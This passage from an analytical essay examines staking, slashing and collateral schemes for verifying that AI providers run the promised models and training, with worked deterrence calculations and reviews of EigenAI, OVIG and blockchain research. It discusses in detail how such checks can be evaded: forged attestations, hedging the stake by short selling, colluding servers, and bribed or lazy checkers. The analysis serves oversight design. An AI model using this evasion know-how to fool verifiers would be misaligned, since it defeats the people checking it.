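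Wealth makes costs harder to interpret. A $5 million expense is serious for a small company and negligible for one seeking a trillion-dollar valuation. The verifier needs to know what an act costs relative to the gain from cheating, and often only the developer knows that. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. Outsiders can't easily check the claimed sacrifices, because they don't know what Anthropic would have earned otherwise.

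Good intentions also don't establish particular facts. A developer that sincerely cares about safety can still miscount its compute or serve a compressed copy of a model without saying so. Even if METR's staff were fully satisfied with Anthropic's safety practices, they could not tell a hospital which weights produced its summary without access to customer data.

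## Setting the stake and the rules for losing it

If costly signals leave too much doubt, a verifier can ask for a forfeitable stake. Its size has to reflect the gain from cheating, the chance of detecting it, and the chance of collecting the money.

Suppose a provider answers 10 million requests a month and could save $0.03 on each, or $300,000 a month, by substituting a cheaper model. The verifier checks 300 randomly chosen answers a month and always recognizes when one came from a substitute.

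### How large the stake has to be

A provider that cares only about money has no reason to cheat if

d × e × S > G

Here d is the chance that the verifier detects the cheating, e is the chance that detection leads to the penalty, S is the stake and G is the gain from cheating. The calculations below assume that the stake keeps its dollar value until the verifier seizes it.

If the provider substitutes every answer, the first check catches it, so d = 1. The stake then has to be just over $300,000 if enforcement is certain. If enforcement works only half the time, perhaps because providers withdraw their money first or judges reject the evidence, the stake has to be $600,000.

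A provider could also substitute only some of its answers. The spot-check formula gives the chance of detection in each case.

| Share of answers substituted | Monthly gain | Chance of detection | Stake needed with certain enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $300,000 | 100% | $300,000 |
| 10% | $30,000 | Almost 100% | $30,000 |
| 1% | $3,000 | 95% | $3,200 |
| 0.1% | $300 | 26% | $1,200 |

A stake that deters full substitution therefore deters partial substitution too. If checks were perfect, one a month would be enough, because a provider that substituted 1% of its answers would face a 1% chance of losing over $300,000 for a gain of $3,000. The other 299 checks matter when each check is unreliable. If a check recognized only one substitute in ten, one check a month would require a stake of $3 million, whereas 300 would still catch full substitution almost every time.

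The gain has to include everything the provider can save before it risks losing the stake. If the verifier examined the records only once a year, the gain would be $3.6 million, and the stake would have to grow to match. The stake also has to stay locked until the checking period ends.

The condition assumes that a provider keeps its savings even after detection. If the penalty also takes back the savings, the provider gains only when it escapes. Writing p for the overall chance of the penalty (d × e), the condition becomes

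p × S > (1 − p) × G

With p at 50%, the required stake falls from $600,000 to $300,000.

### The covert adversary

Cryptographers have studied this kind of deterrence since 2007. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, deals with secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their private data. Earlier protocols assumed either that everyone followed the rules or that some participants would do anything to break them, and protocols built on the second assumption were very inefficient. Aumann and Lindell thought many companies and governments fall in between. They used the term "covert adversary" for a party that is willing to cheat but wants to avoid detection.

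A protocol has a deterrence factor of ε if it detects any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. In the basic protocol, one party prepares two encrypted copies of the computation. The other party opens one at random to check it, and they use the remaining copy. This gives ε = 1/2, and ten copies give 9/10. The protocol deters cheating but can't prevent it, because an attempt that escapes detection can succeed completely.

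A detection guarantee has to apply to each attempt to cheat. A party that cheats in 1% of runs is honest in the other 99%, so no protocol could guarantee catching it in half of all runs. In the table above, the chance of detection likewise falls as the share of substituted answers falls.

In the stake condition, d corresponds to ε. Aumann and Lindell left the penalty to the cheater's fear of embarrassment and lost business. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters* (2012), pointed out that this fear may be weak, because someone who detects cheating may be unable to prove it to anyone else. If Bob catches Alice cheating, he can show a judge his record of their exchange, but he could have invented it. Asharov and Orlandi's protocol therefore gives Bob a certificate that anyone can check and nobody can forge against an honest party. In a staking scheme, such a certificate raises e. *Payment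 Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) uses protocols with this kind of public proof for the same reason.

Asharov and Orlandi also addressed cheats who stop responding. If Alice sees that Bob's next question will expose her, she can refuse to answer, and Bob will suspect her but have no certificate. Their protocol makes her submit signed answers to every possible question before she can know which answer Bob will read. A staking contract could get a similar result by treating a missing record as a failed check, although an honest provider might then lose its stake because of a power cut.

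### What an honest provider pays

Honest providers also have to find the scheme worth joining. They will post a stake only if

B > r × S + a × S

Here B is the benefit of being trusted, such as extra customers or a higher price. The cost of capital over the period is r, and a is the chance of losing the stake through a false alarm.

Suppose each check in the example wrongly flags an honest answer once in 10,000, and one failure costs the provider its stake. Over 300 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 3%, so an honest provider expects to lose about $8,900 a month on a stake of $300,000. Locking up the money costs another $2,500 a month at 10% a year. The provider therefore needs a benefit of more than $11,400 a month, or about a tenth of a cent per request.

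Most of this cost comes from false alarms, and nearly all of it disappears if the provider loses its stake only after two failed checks in the same month. An honest provider's chance of losing its stake then falls to about 0.04%, and its expected loss falls to about $130. A provider that substitutes 1% of its answers still has an 80% chance of failing at least two checks in a month.

This works only when false alarms are independent, so it doesn't help a provider whose unusual settings set off the test. The rule also can't make up for a test with too many false alarms. At the 3% rate of the fingerprinting tool described earlier, an honest provider would fail about nine of 300 checks.

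Weak enforcement also raises costs for honest providers. Doubling the stake to $600,000 doubles their cost of capital to $5,000 a month. It doubles their expected loss from false alarms too, unless whatever blocks half of the valid penalties also blocks half of the mistaken ones.

### Where staking stops working

Suppose a developer expects to gain $10 billion from a secret training run, and the verifier has a 20% chance of detecting it. Even if detection always leads to forfeiture, the stake has to exceed $50 billion to deter the run. At 10% a year, locking up that much money would cost an honest developer $5 billion annually. A 1% annual chance of a false finding would add an expected loss of $500 million a year.

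Few developers could raise such a sum, and those that could would have little reason to. Improving detection to 80% would reduce the stake to $12.5 billion, which is still more than the gain. A regulator could add penalties that don't have to be posted in advance, such as the loss of a licence or of access to new chips. If a state wants a military advantage, its gain may have no price, and then no stake would be large enough.

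Staking works much better in the substitution example, where the gain is modest, cheating has to be frequent to be worthwhile, and every answer can be checked.

### An EigenAI dispute from receipt to slashing

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a model service with automatic slashing. It runs on EigenLayer, a system in which people who have staked coins on Ethereum can pledge the same coins to guarantee other services. EigenAI treats each answer as correct unless someone objects. A dispute goes through six steps:

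1. The customer signs a request that fixes the software package, the type of GPU, the driver version, the rule for choosing tokens and the seed for random numbers.
2. The operator, meaning the provider that runs the model, signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the answer. It publishes the receipt along with encrypted copies of both.
3. For a fixed period, anyone can ask a few verifiers to repeat the work in a "light audit", which cannot lead to slashing, or can file a full challenge.
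4. A full challenge draws a committee of verifiers, with selection weighted by stake. Each member starts a TEE with the approved software. Several key holders check its attestation and then each release part of the decryption key.
5. Each member decrypts the request inside the TEE, runs the model again and votes on whether the answer matches byte for byte.
6. If at least two-thirds vote that it matches, the answer stands. Otherwise the operator loses its stake, and the answer that most of the committee obtained replaces the disputed one.

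An honest operator is safe from losing its stake only if re-runs always produce the same bytes. Alves and colleagues fixed the order of the arithmetic and ran 1,000 prompts on two servers with H100 GPUs. All 10,000 runs matched. The answers also matched when the batch size changed by 20% and when other jobs competed for the GPU. Fixing the order slowed the service by about 1.8%. Answers from A100s never matched those from H100s, so the operator and the committee need the same type of GPU.

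These results are good, but they don't settle whether slashing would be safe. If the runs are independent, 10,000 matches are still compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an honest operator facing 300 checks a month would have about a 9% chance of at least one mismatch each month. Alves and colleagues did find mismatches during testing and traced them to faulty memory, which a byte comparison can't distinguish from dishonesty. They now require error-correcting memory.

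The voting rule also puts the burden on the operator, because one honest verifier can notice a false answer, but just over a third of the committee can take an honest operator's stake. Committee members receive a share of any stake they vote to seize, so a dishonest minority has a reason to vote against the operator. Alves and colleagues assume that honest participants hold at least two-thirds of all stake, but a small committee could still be unrepresentative. If dishonest participants held a quarter of the stake, a random committee of nine would include four or more of them about 17% of the time. Alves and colleagues describe the committee as representing a supermajority of the pledged capital, which would reduce this risk but make each dispute more expensive.

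The paper's deterrence formula assumes that a caught operator keeps none of its gain. With a gain (G) and a stake (S) of $300,000 each, the chance of a successful challenge has to exceed 50%. The diagram's caption uses a simpler ratio, G/S, which would require 100%. That ratio is correct if a caught operator keeps what it has already saved.

Because the challenger also receives part of the seized stake, an operator that expects exposure could have a friend file the challenge first and collect the reward. If the challenger's share were half, the operator would be risking only $150,000 of its $300,000 stake, so the verifier would need to double the stake. Destroying most of the seized money would reduce what the operator could recover this way, but it would leave less to pay people who look for cheating. EigenAI lets its governing body set the shares.

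Eigen Labs announced the launch of its service in September 2025, but its documentation that year called the dispute system a preview. Alves and colleagues report no real dispute that ended in slashing and no measured cost for a challenge.

### OVIG's rules for training

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies staking to cases where a customer pays a provider to train an existing model further. A committee repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training and compares gradients, allowing for differences that the researchers measured between honest runs on different chips.

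The customer puts the provider's payment in escrow, and the provider adds a deposit. If every sampled stretch passes, the provider receives both. One failed stretch costs it the payment and some or all of the deposit. The amount it loses from the deposit, L, has to satisfy

L > [(C − C′) + (1 − p)V] / (p − a) − R

C is the cost of honest training, and C′ is the cost of cheating. V is any further benefit from cheating, such as the value of a hidden backdoor in the model. As before, p is the chance of detection and a is the chance that an honest provider fails. R is the payment in escrow.

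Suppose the provider could save $300,000 by skipping work on a job that pays $500,000. With p = 50% and a = 0.5%, the false-alarm rate that Su and colleagues suggest, the deposit has to be about $106,000. It can be well below the $300,000 saving because the provider also stands to lose the payment. If a backdoor would be worth another $1 million to the provider, the deposit rises to $1.1 million. A customer that considers only the saved computation could set the deposit much too low.

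False alarms reduce what an honest provider can expect to earn, so they also raise the required deposit. Su and colleagues found very few in most of their tests. But when they set the tolerance on one dataset and used it on another, the audit rejected up to 1.1% of honest stretches. At that rate, if the committee sampled 20 stretches and the errors were independent, an honest provider would fail about 20% of the time. The deposit in the simpler example would rise from $106,000 to $500,000, and few honest providers would accept a one-in-five chance of losing both the deposit and the payment. So the tolerance has to be set using honest runs on the same data as the job.

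The audit detected every attack the researchers tried and added 14.3% to the computation for one language model. They did not test the payment rules, which they describe as standard and not their main contribution. The rules also depend on a majority of the committee being honest.

### Two servers and a referee

The two-server method of Anchuri and colleagues requires less trust in the people who judge the dispute, because a referee recomputes only the first step where the servers' calculations diverge. The server that made the error could then lose its stake and pay for the dispute. But if both servers have the same owner, they can return the same false answer without triggering a dispute.

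A smart contract, a program that a blockchain runs automatically, can act as the referee because the task is so small. Kretzler and Schlosser (2022) built such a referee for protocols against covert adversaries and measured what it costs to run. It recomputes a single step of the disputed calculation, and detected cheating leads directly to a financial penalty.

Anchuri and colleagues note that Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that process Ethereum transactions outside the main ledger, already use this method of narrowing down disputes. Ethereum's programs calculate with whole numbers, so they avoid the rounding differences that complicate the method for language models.

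Calling in the second server only after an objection would save computation, but then somebody has to be looking for errors.

### Comparing answers instead of repeating the work

Gaia is a network of language models that run on individuals' computers. It groups together nodes that promise to run the same model. In *Trust, but verify*, Yuan, Snewin and colleagues (2025) propose that approved validators send these nodes the same questions and flag any whose answers are outliers. The validators also record slow responses and errors over each 12-hour period.

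In the experiments, three models with 8 to 27 billion parameters each answered 20 questions 25 times. The average distance between two models' answers was 32 to 65 times the largest spread within any one model's answers. The experiments did not include compressed copies, which are much harder to recognize from text. The method also depends on most nodes in a group being honest, because if most of them ran the same cheap substitute, the honest nodes would be the outliers.

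The proposed penalties reflect the weakness of this evidence. The network might suspend a flagged node without income for several periods and slash only malicious nodes. A three-day suspension costs an honest node three days of income and does no lasting damage to its savings. The proposal leaves the detailed rules to the network.

| Scheme | Who decides | What they repeat | What has to hold | State of development |
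|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenAI | A committee drawn by stake | The whole answer | Two-thirds of stake is honest, and re-runs match exactly | Launched in 2025, with disputes as a preview |
| OVIG | A majority of a committee | Random stretches of training | Most members are honest, and the tolerance fits the job | Audit tested in research, payment rules proposed |
| Refereed delegation | A referee | One step | One server is honest, and both round identically | In use for blockchain transactions, research only for AI models |
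| Gaia | Approved validators | Nothing, since they compare answers | Most nodes are honest | Network operating, penalties proposed |

### Why checkers stop checking

A stake that deters cheating also removes the usual reason to check for it. Suppose a checker spends $30 a month on its 300 checks and receives 10% of any stake it helps seize. Catching the provider would earn the checker $30,000, so checking pays only if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the provider is cheating that month. If the stake deters the provider completely, the checker never earns anything and eventually stops checking. The provider can then cheat until someone becomes suspicious enough to start checking again.

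Rewards from seized stakes can't eliminate cheating by themselves, because they pay nothing unless some cheating continues. EigenAI pays challengers and committee members this way, but it also allows small payments from customers' fees for light audits. No one can lose their stake through a light audit alone, but the audit can provide grounds for a full challenge.

Paying checkers a fixed fee doesn't fully solve the problem, because a checker can take the fee, skip the work and report that everything passed. If cheating is rare, that report will nearly always be correct. OVIG's rules set a fee that covers the committee's costs but mention paying it only when an audit fails. If the committee earned nothing when a provider passed, it would have a reason to fail honest providers.

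A better remedy is to plant wrong answers among the real ones. Suppose the checker receives $60 a month for work that costs it $30, and the verifier plants a wrong answer in one month out of ten. A checker that skips the work saves $30 a month but has a 10% chance of being caught each month. By the same condition that applies to providers, a deposit of just over $300 deters it. The planted answers have to look like real substitutes. The verifier also has to commit to them secretly in advance, so it can later prove that the provider was not to blame.

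Checkers could also submit something that only re-running the model would produce, such as a hash of its internal scores. They would need to keep their submissions secret until everyone had submitted, or one checker could do the work and the rest could copy it. Gaia's proposed validators would encrypt their results for a time, which should prevent such copying.

*TRUST* (2026), a design for a network that audits AI reasoning, would pay auditors according to their performance and slash the stakes of dishonest ones. The auditors would include computer programs, language models and human experts, and the network would reach its conclusions by votes weighted by stake. This design still needs a definition of good performance. If the network rewards auditors for agreeing with the majority, an auditor that expects the others to approve everything without checking will do best by approving everything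 too.

A checker that finds cheating could take a bribe to keep quiet. In the example, the checker would earn $30,000 by reporting the provider, and the provider would lose $300,000, so both would benefit from any bribe between those amounts. Assigning several checkers at random, without telling them who the others are, makes such a bribe harder to arrange.

The simplest solution is to use people who have another reason to check. A hospital, for example, wants its summaries to come from the model it chose, even if it earns no reward for checking. A regulator can pay inspectors a salary and judge them by how many planted errors they find.

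### Courts, regulators and escrow agents

Automatic slashing works best with evidence that a program can check, such as two hashes that should match. A court, a regulator or an escrow agent could hold the same money as a bond and also consider explanations for a mismatch, such as a faulty memory chip or a contract that didn't specify the numerical precision.

This can make the scheme cheaper for honest providers even if enforcement is less certain. Suppose an institution collects 80% of the penalties it should and overturns nine out of ten false alarms. The stake in the substitution example has to rise from $300,000 to $375,000, which costs $3,125 a month in capital. The expected loss from false alarms falls to about $1,100 a month, even if one failed check is enough to start a case. The total is about $4,200 a month, compared with $11,400 under automatic slashing. A $50,000 hearing for every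 false alarm would add about $1,500 a month.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a bond of this type for deployed AI agents. A regulator could require the bond in high-impact uses. People affected by the agent would help decide how much compute it receives. The company deploying it would post the bond, which could be destroyed after a finding of harm. One part of the system would establish the facts, for example from signed hardware reports, and another would judge whether those facts amounted to harm. The finding of harm could be challenged.

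In return, the company's liability would be capped while it stayed within the authorized limits, which increases the benefit of taking part without changing the size of the bond. Chandra and colleagues also expect people to read a large bond as a sign of the company's confidence. Their proposal is a mathematical model. They exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm from it, and want a fixed safety limit for such harm that public support cannot override.

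A court, unlike a smart contract, can order a company to pay more than it deposited, but this helps only if the court can find the company and its assets. Faust, Hazay and colleagues note in *New paper accepted at PKC 2022* (2022) that covert security and public proof of cheating work well when the parties have known identities and care about their reputations. A large cloud company fits that description, so its deposit can be smaller than what it could gain by cheating, while an anonymous reseller may have only its deposit to lose.

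Institutions also have problems. A case may take years, and a regulator may hesitate to penalize an important domestic company. Two rival states are unlikely to accept each other's courts, so they would need a third party they both trust to hold the money and judge the evidence.

The two approaches can be combined. A failed check could freeze the stake before the provider can withdraw it, and an arbitrator could then have 30 days to look for an innocent explanation. The stake was already locked up, so the freeze costs an honest provider nothing extra unless it has to post a second stake to keep operating. In the example, a second $300,000 stake would cost it $2,500 for the month.

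## When the collateral depends on the system it guarantees

Collateral is tied if its value or its seizure depends on the system it guarantees, and independent otherwise. If a company stakes $100 million of its own shares and is caught cheating, the stake may lose value because exposure can drive customers away and lower the share price, whereas $100 million in cash would keep its value. Almost all the research on tied collateral comes from blockchains, so most of its applications to AI developers are inferences.

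### What a developer might pledge

Operators of a decentralized network usually stake the network's own token. The token's price depends largely on confidence in the network, so a proven fraud can reduce the value of every stake at once. EigenAI's operators instead pledge ether, Ethereum's currency, whose price would probably change little if one AI service failed.

A company without a token could pledge its shares or future revenue, but both shrink if customers leave. Revenue the company has already earned is better collateral because it can still be seized if that happens. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes using the earnings of people who run AI jobs on their own computers as their stake, and auditing each worker less often as the stake grows. Suppose a worker could gain one full payment by cheating on a job, and an audit detects cheating 90% of the time. If the worker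 has 100 payments at stake, auditing about 1.1% of its jobs is enough to deter it. A new worker has no earnings at stake yet, so the network always audits its first job and requires a deposit of about a ninth of one payment. A cheater can return under a new name, but must build up its stake again from zero.

Chips are another obvious form of collateral, because AI companies already own them. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) suggests "compute bonds", in which AI agents deposit GPU-hours or inference credits and forfeit them if they break a contract or fail a recertification. The paper covers the idea in one short paragraph and leaves the design to future work. The proposal is for AI agents that trade and sign contracts, so applying it to the companies that develop models is an inference.

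At $1.47 an hour, the low H100 rental price mentioned earlier, a $100 million bond would equal about 68 million GPU-hours, or the use of 7,800 chips for a year. Other companies could use those chips, so catching one developer cheating would hardly change their value. But an international pause on large training runs could lower the price of all such chips just when developers had the most to gain from cheating.

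Credits for the developer's own service are much weaker collateral. If the developer is found to have been swapping models, few people will want credits for its service. Forfeiting them also costs the developer only what it would have spent to honour them, which may be far less than their list price.

Even when the collateral's value doesn't depend on the system it guarantees, the decision to seize it can. Suppose a program holds a stake in dollars and returns it whenever the developer's servers send a clean attestation. A developer that can forge attestations can cheat and still get its money back.

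### A worked example

Suppose a developer stakes $100 million and could gain $60 million by cheating. There is an 80% chance that the verifier detects the cheating and seizes the stake. With independent collateral, the expected loss from seizure is $80 million, so the developer would lose a net $20 million on average by cheating.

Suppose a developer stakes $100 million of its own token, and the price falls 70% when its cheating comes to light. The developer loses the full $100 million, $70 million from the fall in price and $30 million from the seizure. The stake deters cheating as well as cash would, but the victims can recover only $30 million.

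The developer can protect itself by selling the token short, which means borrowing tokens, selling them at today's price and buying them back later to return them. If it sells $100 million short, it makes $70 million from the fall in price. Its net loss if the cheating is exposed is then $30 million. This makes its expected loss $24 million, so cheating is profitable. Ignoring the cost of borrowing, cheating breaks even with a short position of about $36 million, so the developer doesn't have to hedge the whole stake.

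A tied stake can also gain value when cheating succeeds. Suppose the developer stakes shares, and a model from a secret training run would raise their price by 50% if the run went undetected. If the chance of that is 20%, the rise is worth an expected $10 million, assuming the $60 million doesn't already include it. The margin of deterrence then falls from $20 million to $10 million. If the price doubled instead, the margin would fall to zero.

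| Stake of $100 million | Loss on exposure | Expected loss | Expected gain | Margin of deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent asset | $100m | $80m | $60m | $20m |
| Own token, which falls 70%, without a hedge | $100m | $80m | $60m | $20m |
| Own token, which falls 70%, with $100m sold short | $30m | $24m | $60m | −$36m |
| Shares that rise 50% if nobody detects the cheating | $100m | $80m | $70m | $10m |

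### Collapse and targeted punishment

The loss in the unhedged case has two parts, and blockchain researchers have studied the difference between them. They worry about attacks that make a network accept two conflicting versions of its ledger, so that the attacker can spend the same coins twice. Bitcoin's inventor argued that anyone powerful enough to do this would find it more profitable to follow the rules than to destroy the value of their own coins.

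Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, point out that there is little evidence that such attacks crash a currency's price. Even if they did, honest owners would suffer as much as the attacker. Bitcoin's users could also threaten to change the hash function that miners compute, which would make the attacker's specialized machines worthless, along with everyone else's.

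Budish and colleagues call an attack *cheap* if the attacker suffers no economic consequences afterwards. An attack is *expensive due to collapse* if the attacker loses only because the asset loses value for everyone. It is *expensive in the absence of collapse* if the attacker would lose something even if the price stayed the same, while honest participants keep everything. Slashing is meant to make attacks expensive in this last sense, but Budish and colleagues proved that it can do so only under certain conditions.

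| Assumptions about honest participants and the network | Attacker's share of the resources | Can a protocol guarantee that the attacker, and only the attacker, loses? |
|---|---|---|
| Some honest participants may be offline, but messages arrive within a known time | At least one-half | No |
| All honest stakers are online, but messages may be delayed for an unknown time | At least one-third | No, and it can't guarantee a loss even if honest participants suffer too |
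| All honest stakers are online, and messages arrive within a known time | Less than two-thirds | Yes, with staking and slashing |

When honest participants may be offline, attackers with half the resources can stay silent, build their own version of the ledger and publish it later. Someone who arrives afterwards sees two groups of equal size with conflicting histories and can't tell which group was hiding, so any rule that punished the attackers would punish honest participants if the roles were reversed.

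When messages may be delayed indefinitely, an attacker can send conflicting messages to two honest groups that can't yet reach each other, then sell its stake before they discover the conflict. Slashing therefore works only if proof of guilt reaches everyone before the attacker can withdraw, and honest participants then agree on who loses what. Attackers with smaller shares than those in the first two rows can't carry out the attack against a suitable protocol.

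These theorems are about ledgers, where conflicting signatures can prove guilt. They don't transfer directly to claims about models or chips, but the distinction is still useful. In the worked example, $70 million of the loss comes from collapse, and a short sale can cancel it. That loss also falls on employees and outside shareholders who had nothing to do with the cheating. Budish and colleagues leave short positions out of their measure of cost, so an attack that is expensive by their definition could still be profitable.

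They also note that participants in a blockchain can confiscate only what the ledger controls, so they can vote to take someone's staked coins but not someone's hardware. Seizing a compute bond made of physical chips would therefore require a court, or a custodian who already had the chips.

### Price loss and bribery

*STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) makes the stronger claim that a fall in the token's price may provide no protection against bribery. Suppose 300 people each stake $1 million in a network's token, and an attack needs the help of 100 of them. Assume there is no slashing, but that a successful attack makes the token worthless, so that the threat of a price fall is as strong as it can be.

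An outsider offers each staker a bribe. Stakers who accept get slightly more than the normal reward if the attack fails, and a small sum, say $100, if it succeeds.

| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Staker refuses | $1m plus the normal reward | Nothing |
| Staker accepts | $1m plus slightly more than the normal reward | $100 |

Accepting is better in both columns, because one staker's refusal doesn't save the token. If everyone reasons this way, the attack succeeds and costs the outsider about $100 for each staker it needed, or $10,000 in total. With slashing, stakers who accept lose their $1 million, while those who refuse keep it even if the attack succeeds. The bribe then has to exceed $1 million per staker, so the attack costs over $100 million, a third of the total stake.

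All three researchers listed their affiliation as EigenLabs, which builds a staking system and so has a commercial interest in showing that slashing works. The argument is sound under its assumptions, but it applies only when there are many stakers and none of them expects to change the outcome alone. A single developer deciding whether to cheat does not meet that condition, because its own decision causes the fall in price.

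Committees that judge disputes are closer to the blockchain case, and so are employees who own shares in a company with a hidden training run. An employee who expects a colleague to reveal the run anyway gains nothing financially by refusing a bribe to stay silent. These are inferences, and employees also care about the law and their consciences.

### Control without exposure

A staker can also avoid losses from a fall in price by selling its financial exposure to the stake while keeping control of it. In liquid staking on Ethereum, people deposit ether in a pool, operators use it to confirm transactions, and the pool issues tradable tokens that are claims on the deposits. An operator can sell these tokens and still control the ether behind them.

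Dordal i Carreras, Heesen and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Liquid Staking and the Control-Exposure Wedge*, model an operator that sells its tokens before deciding whether to attack. It has to leave only a share x of its stake as a bond. If token buyers expect no attack, the largest gain that the arrangement can deter is

S × [(1 − τ)λ + d × x + (1 − d) × min(γ, x)]

S is the stake needed for an attack, λ is the normal reward, τ is the share of the reward that the pool takes as a fee, d is the fall in ether's price after an attack, and γ is the share of the attacking stake that the network slashes. With ordinary staking, the operator bears the full price fall and the full slashing, so the limit is S × [λ + d + (1 − d)γ].

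In their illustration, the price falls by 40%, the network slashes 45% of the stake, the reward is 9.5%, and the pool takes half of it. The table applies these figures to each $100 million that the operator controls. The last three bond levels match requirements that Dordal i Carreras and colleagues found at real pools in December 2025.

| Arrangement | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|
| Ordinary staking | $76.5m |
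| Pool with a 32.5% bond (Rocket Pool) | $37.3m |
| Pool with a 7.5% bond (Lido's module open to anyone) | $12.3m |
| Pool with no required bond (Lido's module for approved operators) | $4.8m |

These amounts illustrate the model and are not estimates of what an attack on Ethereum would earn. The formula also leaves out some differences between the pools. Lido, for example, gets some protection from approving the operators in its main module.

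The market partly corrects this, because buyers who suspect an attack pay less for the tokens, so the attacker makes less by selling them. But the tokens are priced in ether, so their price reflects only losses inside the pool. It doesn't include the harm from a general fall in the value of ether, which also hurts people who never used the pool.

A developer's founders could similarly keep control of the company while passing most of the financial risk to someone else, though this is again an inference. They might pledge $100 million of shares and then borrow $70 million against them, on terms that let the lender claim only the shares. The founders would still control what the company trained, but if the shares collapsed, they would keep the $70 million and the lender would bear most of the loss. A verifier that accepts shares therefore needs to know who would bear the loss and whether those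 people make the decisions.

### One stake behind several promises

Restaking, which means pledging the same collateral to several services, makes a large stake affordable, but a staker can lose that collateral only once. Alves and colleagues give the affordability as an advantage of EigenLayer, whose pool of ether is far larger than a new AI network could raise for itself.

Suppose the developer in the worked example uses its $100 million to guarantee three separate claims and could gain $60 million by cheating on each. Cheating on only one claim is unprofitable. If it cheats on all three, it gains $180 million. Its chance of losing the stake rises to 99.2% if the three checks are independent, but its expected loss is only $99 million. The shared stake would have to be over $181 million to deter the developer from cheating on all three.

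Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024), in *Robust Restaking Networks*, analyse this problem for whole networks. In one of their examples, three stakers with one unit of stake each can corrupt four services, gaining four units and losing three. A safe network can also become unsafe by accident. If a software error destroys some of the stake, an attack that was slightly unprofitable may become profitable, and the stake lost in that attack may then make another attack possible.

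A buffer limits the damage. Suppose every group capable of attacking a set of services has at least 1 + γ times as much at stake as it could gain (γ here is the size of the buffer). If an accident then destroys a share ψ of all stake, the total loss, including any later attacks, is at most

(1 + 1/γ) × ψ

With a 10% buffer, an accident that destroys 0.1% of the stake can lead to a total loss of at most 1.1%. With a 1% buffer, the limit is about 10%.

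A customer of one service can't easily tell whether the whole network has such a buffer. Durvasula and Roughgarden therefore derive a second guarantee for a chosen group of services, which counts only stake that backs nothing outside the group. This guarantee covers only attacks in which every participant adds to the profit. Both guarantees require a reasonable estimate of what an attacker could gain, and that would be hard to estimate for a secret training run.

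### Judges who depend on the same system

Tied collateral can also make the people who are supposed to seize it reluctant to do so. This is an inference from their incentives, not a finding from the blockchain studies. Suppose a network's disputes committee members own $200 million of its token. If they convict a major operator and the token falls 70%, they lose $140 million, while the stake they seize is worth only $30 million. They therefore have a strong reason to acquit the operator or settle quietly. In the worked example, deterrence disappears once the chance of detection and seizure falls from 80% to 60%.

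A regulator could face a similar conflict if the country's pension funds owned the developer's shares or its armed forces relied on the developer's models. A committee member who had sold the token short would have the opposite bias, because they would profit from convicting an honest operator.

EigenAI's committee is less exposed to this conflict, because slashing one AI operator should hardly affect ether's price. But the committee depends on the same infrastructure as the operators it judges, since both have their stakes on EigenLayer. Alves and colleagues also assume that the committee's TEEs are intact.

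If a committee member could forge an attestation, the key holders might give it the means to decrypt a customer's confidential request. It could also vote without running the model. But it couldn't decide the verdict alone, since honest members would still run the model and get the right answer.

The danger is much greater when a program accepts a clean attestation as proof of compliance, because a developer that can forge the report then has no chance of losing its stake, however large the stake is. The average chance of seizure can hide this problem. If one developer in twenty could forge reports, the average would fall only from 80% to 76%, but those developers would know they could forge reports and would be the most likely to cheat.

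### The case for tied collateral

The main advantage of tied collateral is that companies already have it. A young developer may own shares worth $1 billion on paper but be unable to spare $100 million in cash. At a 10% annual cost of capital, locking up that much cash would cost $10 million a year. Locking up shares that the founders intended to keep anyway would cost much less.

Long-term owners also have more to lose than the stake. If exposure would reduce the value of a founder's unhedged $1 billion holding by 70%, the expected loss is $560 million, far more than the $60 million gain. The founder faces this loss with or without a formal stake. A lock-up strengthens the deterrent by preventing the founder from selling before the cheating is exposed.

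The organization that runs a system may share this interest. In the model of Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, a pool that charges fees prefers to prevent attacks even if it doesn't care about the wider damage, because attacks drive away honest operators and reduce its income. A cloud company that hosts AI providers might have the same reason to prevent fraud on its platform.

The staked token also may not fall in price after exposure. If it keeps its value, the verifier can seize the full $100 million. If it falls, an unhedged owner still loses the same amount, but some or all of the loss comes from the lower price. Tied collateral is therefore reasonable for a developer that makes its own decisions, can't hedge and expects to stay in business. It becomes unreliable when the developer can shift the loss to someone else, and it compensates victims poorly if the price falls.

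### Testing the remedies

*Independent assets* most directly solve the problem of value. A third party could hold government bonds, and the interest would reduce the cost of locking them up. A verifier could also build up a stake by holding back some of the developer's revenue, as in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*. At $1 million a day, the stake would take 100 days to reach $100 million, and the verifier would need to check more often until then.

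Independent collateral doesn't prevent short selling. A developer with $100 million in bonds at stake could sell $100 million of its own shares short and make $70 million if the price fell 70% when its violation was exposed. This would be riskier than hedging a stake in shares, because the developer would have no staked shares to offset its loss if the price rose. The verifier should ban such positions or require the developer and its executives to disclose them. Either rule would be hard to enforce if a friend or a related company held the position. Shares that don't trade publicly are harder to sell short, but they are harder to value and to sell after a seizure.

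The verifier can apply a *discount*, counting a tied asset at less than its market price. If it expects a 70% fall and assumes the developer has hedged the whole stake, it should count each dollar of tokens as 30 cents. The required stake in the worked example then rises from $75 million in independent assets to $250 million in tokens. If the fall could be 90%, the required stake rises to $750 million. Nobody knows the size of the fall in advance, and even with the right estimate, a developer could defeat the discount by taking a short position larger than its stake.

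Insurance helps victims more than it deters cheats. Deb and colleagues propose that users buy insurance against an attack, with claims paid from slashed stakes. The network would destroy part of each slashed stake, so an attacker that had also bought insurance couldn't recover its whole stake. The researchers also advise paying claims in the same currency as the losses. By that reasoning, a hospital that paid dollars for the wrong model should be insured in dollars.

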